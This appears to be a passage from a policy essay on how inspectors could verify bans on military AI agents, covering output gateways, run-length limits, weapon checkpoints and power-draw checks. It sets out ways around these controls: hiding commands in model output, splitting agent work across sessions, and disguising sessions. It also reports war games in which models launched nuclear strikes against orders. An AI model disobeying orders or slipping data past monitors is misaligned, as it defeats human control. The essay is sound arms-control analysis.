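Some sites will need an outgoing link, perhaps to send summaries to other ministries. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that fingerprints all traffic for later checks, replaces unused parts of each message with agreed random values, and releases messages on a fixed schedule. Data could still be hidden in the wording of the model's answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) used the shared-randomness check to limit this.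 On a model with 30 billion parameters, they cut the hidden information to under 0.5% of the maximum, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. They estimate that a thief who could otherwise smuggle out a one-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days.

This protects well against theft but much less well against an agent, whose commands are tiny. The gateway's designers estimate that about 0.1 hidden bits per token would still get through. A 200-byte command would therefore fit in about 16,000 tokens of ordinary-looking summaries, and an accomplice's computer outside could extract it and carry it out.

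Records of outgoing connections are probably the most dangerous evidence on this list for the host to share, because they would show which foreign networks it had entered, and one of those might well belong to the inspecting state. It makes more sense for inspectors to confirm that there are no outgoing connections than to read records of them.

Traffic patterns can also reveal agents. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that different agents produce distinctive traffic, which an eavesdropper can use to identify them and infer private facts about their users. Inspectors could use the same technique, but it would also reveal information about the analysts. The study used prompts that brought out each agent's typical behavior, so it provides little evidence that the technique would work on an agent whose owner is disguising it.

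### Limits on run length

Harack and colleagues suggest that a host could declare an inference plan that lists the approved model, the hardware, and limits such as the number of tokens or repetitions per request. Inspectors could check the plan once, and equipment in the server hall could enforce it.

For the analysis tool, the plan might let the model read long documents but write at most 4,000 tokens before the server clears its memory. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second for ten hours produces 1.8 million tokens, so the host would have to split the agent's work into 450 sessions and pass notes from each to the next.

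This makes sampling much more effective. Suppose 1,000 analysts each ask 40 questions a day, or 1.2 million sessions a month on the 25 general-purpose servers. The agent's 450 sessions are about 0.04% of them. If the inspecting state checked 8,000 sessions at random, fewer than 1% of the total, it would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the agent's.

The checking program would then have to recognize that session. Sessions in which analysts study captured hacking tools could look similar. If the program wrongly flagged one innocent session in a thousand, an honest host would face eight false alarms a month. A careful host could also rewrite the agent's notes to resemble analysts' questions. The calculation fails if the same servers also run bulk work, such as translating every intercepted message, which could add millions of sessions a day.

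A limit enforced by the equipment needs no reports, so it discloses almost nothing. The sampling discloses more, since the number of sessions shows how busy the analysts are. The host could hide this by adding meaningless sessions to keep the daily total constant.

| Evidence | Could it tell the network agent from the analysis tool? | What it could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved models | No, unless the list has only narrow models | How often the host updates its models |
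| Proof that outputs came from the declared model | No, but it makes the records trustworthy | Questions and answers, if the sealed room leaks |
| Records of tool calls | Yes, if the agent's software uses the gateway | Databases, and the people under surveillance |
| Check for outgoing links | Yes, if the network is truly closed | The layout of the network |
| Log of outgoing connections | Probably | Foreign networks that the host has entered |
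| Limits on run length | Partly, by making sampling practical | How busy the analysts are |

The best combination for this site is probably a closed network, short sessions, and a general-purpose model confined to a few servers. Together, these measures would make it very hard to run the network agent from the declared cluster, and the inspecting state would see almost none of the host's work.

### Weapons and other mobile devices

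AI agents can run without a data center. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, enough to equip a server cabinet on a ship. The gateway's designers assume that a large inference cluster produces 2,000 tokens per chip per second. At that rate, 16 chips could run 640 agents at 50 tokens per second each. A very large model would run more slowly, so the chips would support fewer agents, but even 50 could do a lot of damage.

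Most research on checking AI in mobile equipment concerns weapons. Mittelsteadt's 2021 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *AI Verification: Mechanisms to Ensure AI Arms Control Compliance*, examines how inspectors could establish that AI does not control a particular function, such as firing. Earlier writers had often assumed that inspectors would need to read all of a weapon's software, which no military would allow.

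Mittelsteadt proposes dividing a weapon into zones. On a drone, the part that releases the missile would be a verification zone, open to inspectors. The operating system and navigation software would be quarantine zones, which would stay secret, and inspectors would assume they contain AI. Every instruction to the missile release would have to pass through a checkpoint, a short program between the zones. Inspectors would read the checkpoint's code to confirm that it accepts an order to fire only from a human operator. It could still accept target coordinates from an AI.

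Inspectors could also open the drone and look for AI chips. This would reveal less about the drone than reading its software, but it could miss AI running on ordinary processors, especially on small drones.

The host could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved code and check the software against it on later visits. A sensor could also monitor Van Eck radiation, the faint radio emissions from electronics running code, and raise an alarm if the pattern changed. In Pentagon-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. On a working drone, aging circuits, power lines and radar jamming would also change the pattern.

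Mittelsteadt presents these as ideas for engineers to test, and concedes that the parts of existing weapons may be too interconnected to divide this way. The checkpoint idea fits the imaginary site quite well, where the outgoing network link corresponds to the missile release.

Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about weapons. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort. An inspection thorough enough to be convincing would probably reveal how the weapon works. Armed forces also update software often, so an approval could soon be out of date. An AI elsewhere could control a weapon that has no AI on board, although jamming might cut the connection.

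Several proposals could narrow the problem of checking whether AI agents are in use. The host could show that a weapon's computer is too weak to operate the weapon without a person. A chip could shut down when used outside set rules, as civilian satellite navigation receivers must above certain speeds or altitudes. Another proposal would lock each device to one approved model, but the hardware for this is speculative and the lock would prevent updates. Inspectors might also learn something from captured weapons or wreckage, though only after a war had begun.

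### Predicting what a military model will do

Some governments may prefer to regulate how military agents behave instead of banning them. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) popularized an argument that such rules are not feasible. The underlying study is *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), by Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

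Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors could measure a physical property of a missile and compare it with an agreed standard, but a model's parameters can't be checked this way. They conclude that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They cite war games in which all five language models tested tended to escalate, and later ones in which some of 12 newer models launched nuclear strikes against orders. The war games were simulations and all the models are now old, but the lack of a verification method does not depend on the results.

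A simple ban on AI agents would be easier to verify than a rule on their conduct, which is an argument for a ban. Inspectors checking a ban would need to find out whether agents are running, which is difficult. If the rule were instead that agents must not escalate, inspectors would also have to predict how each agent would act in a crisis, which nobody can do.

Fujimoto and Benz favor monitoring computing power, but only for military AI, to avoid burdening civilian developers. Their argument depends on the hypothesis that computing power predicts danger better for military AI than for AI generally, and they call for experiments to test it. Help Net Security recommends the monitoring without mentioning this hypothesis. A limit on military computing alone would also be easy to evade, because a defense ministry could run its agents on a civilian company's chips.

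### The case for checking training or chips instead

Many specialists would focus verification on training rather than use. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring by checking whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Baker and colleagues deliberately left small-scale uses of AI out of their study. A cap on training targets the few places able to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can check compliance without asking what the model is for. It would also slow improvements in all future agents, including those on ships and laptops.

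Checking training is easier than checking for agents, but it is still hard. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computing a dishonest operator could hide despite a power record. In the worst case, the record ruled out nothing. An operator who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41% of the declared capacity. Under the strictest conditions, including the right to rerun the declared work, the share fell to 5.9%. If that share applies to peak speed, the hypothetical site could still hide about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP a month, which is more than the training cap.

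The larger objection is that a training cap would not stop the network agent, because the site's general-purpose model can already power it and still could after ten years of perfect compliance with the cap.

A limit on chips also limits agents, since each agent needs computing power. But if the site sealed 4,000 of its 5,000 chips, the remaining 1,000 could still run 40,000 agents at the gateway designers' rate of 40 agents per chip. To limit agents to a few hundred, the host would have to switch off nearly all of its chips, which would also end most of its permitted analysis.

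Whether to cap training or ban agents therefore depends on which models governments fear. If the danger comes mainly from future models, a training cap is the better use of inspectors, and a poorly checked ban on agents might only lead to accusations that neither side could settle. If existing models are already dangerous as agents, governments will have to check for agents, which is harder. They could start with a narrower ban on agents that act on other countries' networks, because inspectors can look for the network connection such an agent needs.
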